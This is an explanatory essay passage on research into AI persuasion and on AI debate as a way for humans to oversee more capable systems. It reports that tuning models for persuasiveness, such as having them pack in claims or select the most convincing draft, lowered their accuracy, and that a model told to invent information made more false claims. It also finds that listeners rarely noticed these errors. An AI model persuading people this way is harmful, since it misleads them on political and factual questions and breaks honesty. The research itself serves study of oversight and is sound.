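An AI system will argue for whatever position an experimenter assigns, so researchers can study what persuades people separately from what the speaker believes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation.

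The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than one point.

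The researchers then checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In another method, which closely resembled the advocate with ten drafts, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With openly available models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

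The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They lean towards thinking that inaccuracy is a by-product, perhaps because a model that has to produce many claims quickly will produce some false ones. Even so, the conversations that persuade listeners most contain a larger share of errors.

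In June 2026, some of the same researchers published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The debaters among the human experts had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. The participants didn't know whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

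| Human persuaders | Change in listeners' agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a contest among the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters still lost after coaching in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters, which reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

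Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far listeners moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners were also very bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why more claims persuade better. People may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, a list of ten arguments for AI risk would persuade partly because it is long.

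In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI had also raised more for Save the Children than the canvassers had, by an average of about 15p out of a £1 bonus, but that difference was gone after four and a half months.

Neither experiment measured how often persuasion leads people to a false conclusion, because a political position such as support for a tax is partly a matter of values. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two experiments that come closer, one in which AI talked people into conspiracy beliefs and another in which it talked people out of them. If a system can do both about equally well, its success in convincing someone is no evidence that what it said is true.

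### Two AI debaters and a judge

None of these persuaders faced an opponent. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than their human judges. Two systems would argue for opposite answers, and a person would decide between them. The proposal works only if defending a lie is harder than exposing one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges find the right answer in "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" (2024). Two language models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge could not read the story, but could see which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. When the judges were weaker language models, the figures were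 76% and 48%.

Suppose two human judges each choose between two answers, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 88%. The first judge's choice has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the second's has a ratio of about 7. Someone who gave an answer a 20% chance of being correct should raise that to 27% if the first judge picks it, or to 65% if the second does.

Khan and colleagues also made their debaters more persuasive, partly by generating many arguments and selecting the one a judge was most likely to accept. A similar method had made Hackenburg's models less accurate, but in the debates it made the judges more accurate, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the opponent. When a model argued for an answer without an opponent, making it more persuasive did not improve the judges' accuracy.

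Later experiments were less uniformly encouraging. In "On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs" (2024), Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate worked better than a single adviser on every kind of task when the adviser was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. But debate clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and results on other tasks were mixed.

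In "AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims" (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked human judges to assess factual claims about COVID-19, on which many already had strong beliefs. Judges who read a debate between two AI systems were about 10% more accurate than those who heard from only one. Debate also helped people with sceptical views about COVID-19, but less than it helped people with mainstream views.

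### When an opponent helps

An opponent helps the listener judge which side is right by exposing false claims. Suppose each side in a dispute makes ten factual claims, of which one is false for the side that is right and four are false for the side that is wrong. If the opponent exposes each false claim half the time and never discredits a true one, the side that is right gets through 50% of debates with no claim exposed, and the side that is wrong gets through about 6%. Getting through a debate this way is therefore evidence that a side is right, with a likelihood ratio of 8. Without an opponent, no claims are exposed, so both sides always get through and the ratio is 1.

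The ratio depends heavily on how easily the opponent can expose an error. If he manages it only 10% of the time, the two sides escape in 90% and 66% of debates, and the ratio drops to about 1.4. If he can make a true claim look as bad as a false one, his attacks provide no evidence. Levy had this worry about dialectical superiority, which Goldman hoped novices could use as a sign of expertise. The AI experiments partly avoid the problem by using the same model for both sides, so that neither wins through greater skill.

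The AI debates about stories had nearly ideal conditions, since the right answer was in a text, the judge could trust the quotations, and the debaters could write at length. At the Munk Debate, each of the four speakers had six minutes for an opening statement, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion. Nobody checked quotations, and no text contained the answer. Bengio later had to correct von Wendt's summary, which presented Bengio's figure of 10% to 50% for superhuman AI as his estimate of existential risk. If a careful listener with a recording could make that mistake, many people in the hall probably made similar ones.

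The sceptics and concerned participants who argued for eight weeks in 2023 had far more time, and they still barely changed their views. Debate could not settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, because neither side could point to a fact that showed the other's central claim was false. Debate works better on narrower claims, such as what an AI system did in a safety test or what researchers said in a survey, because an opponent can produce the document that shows whether the claim is true.
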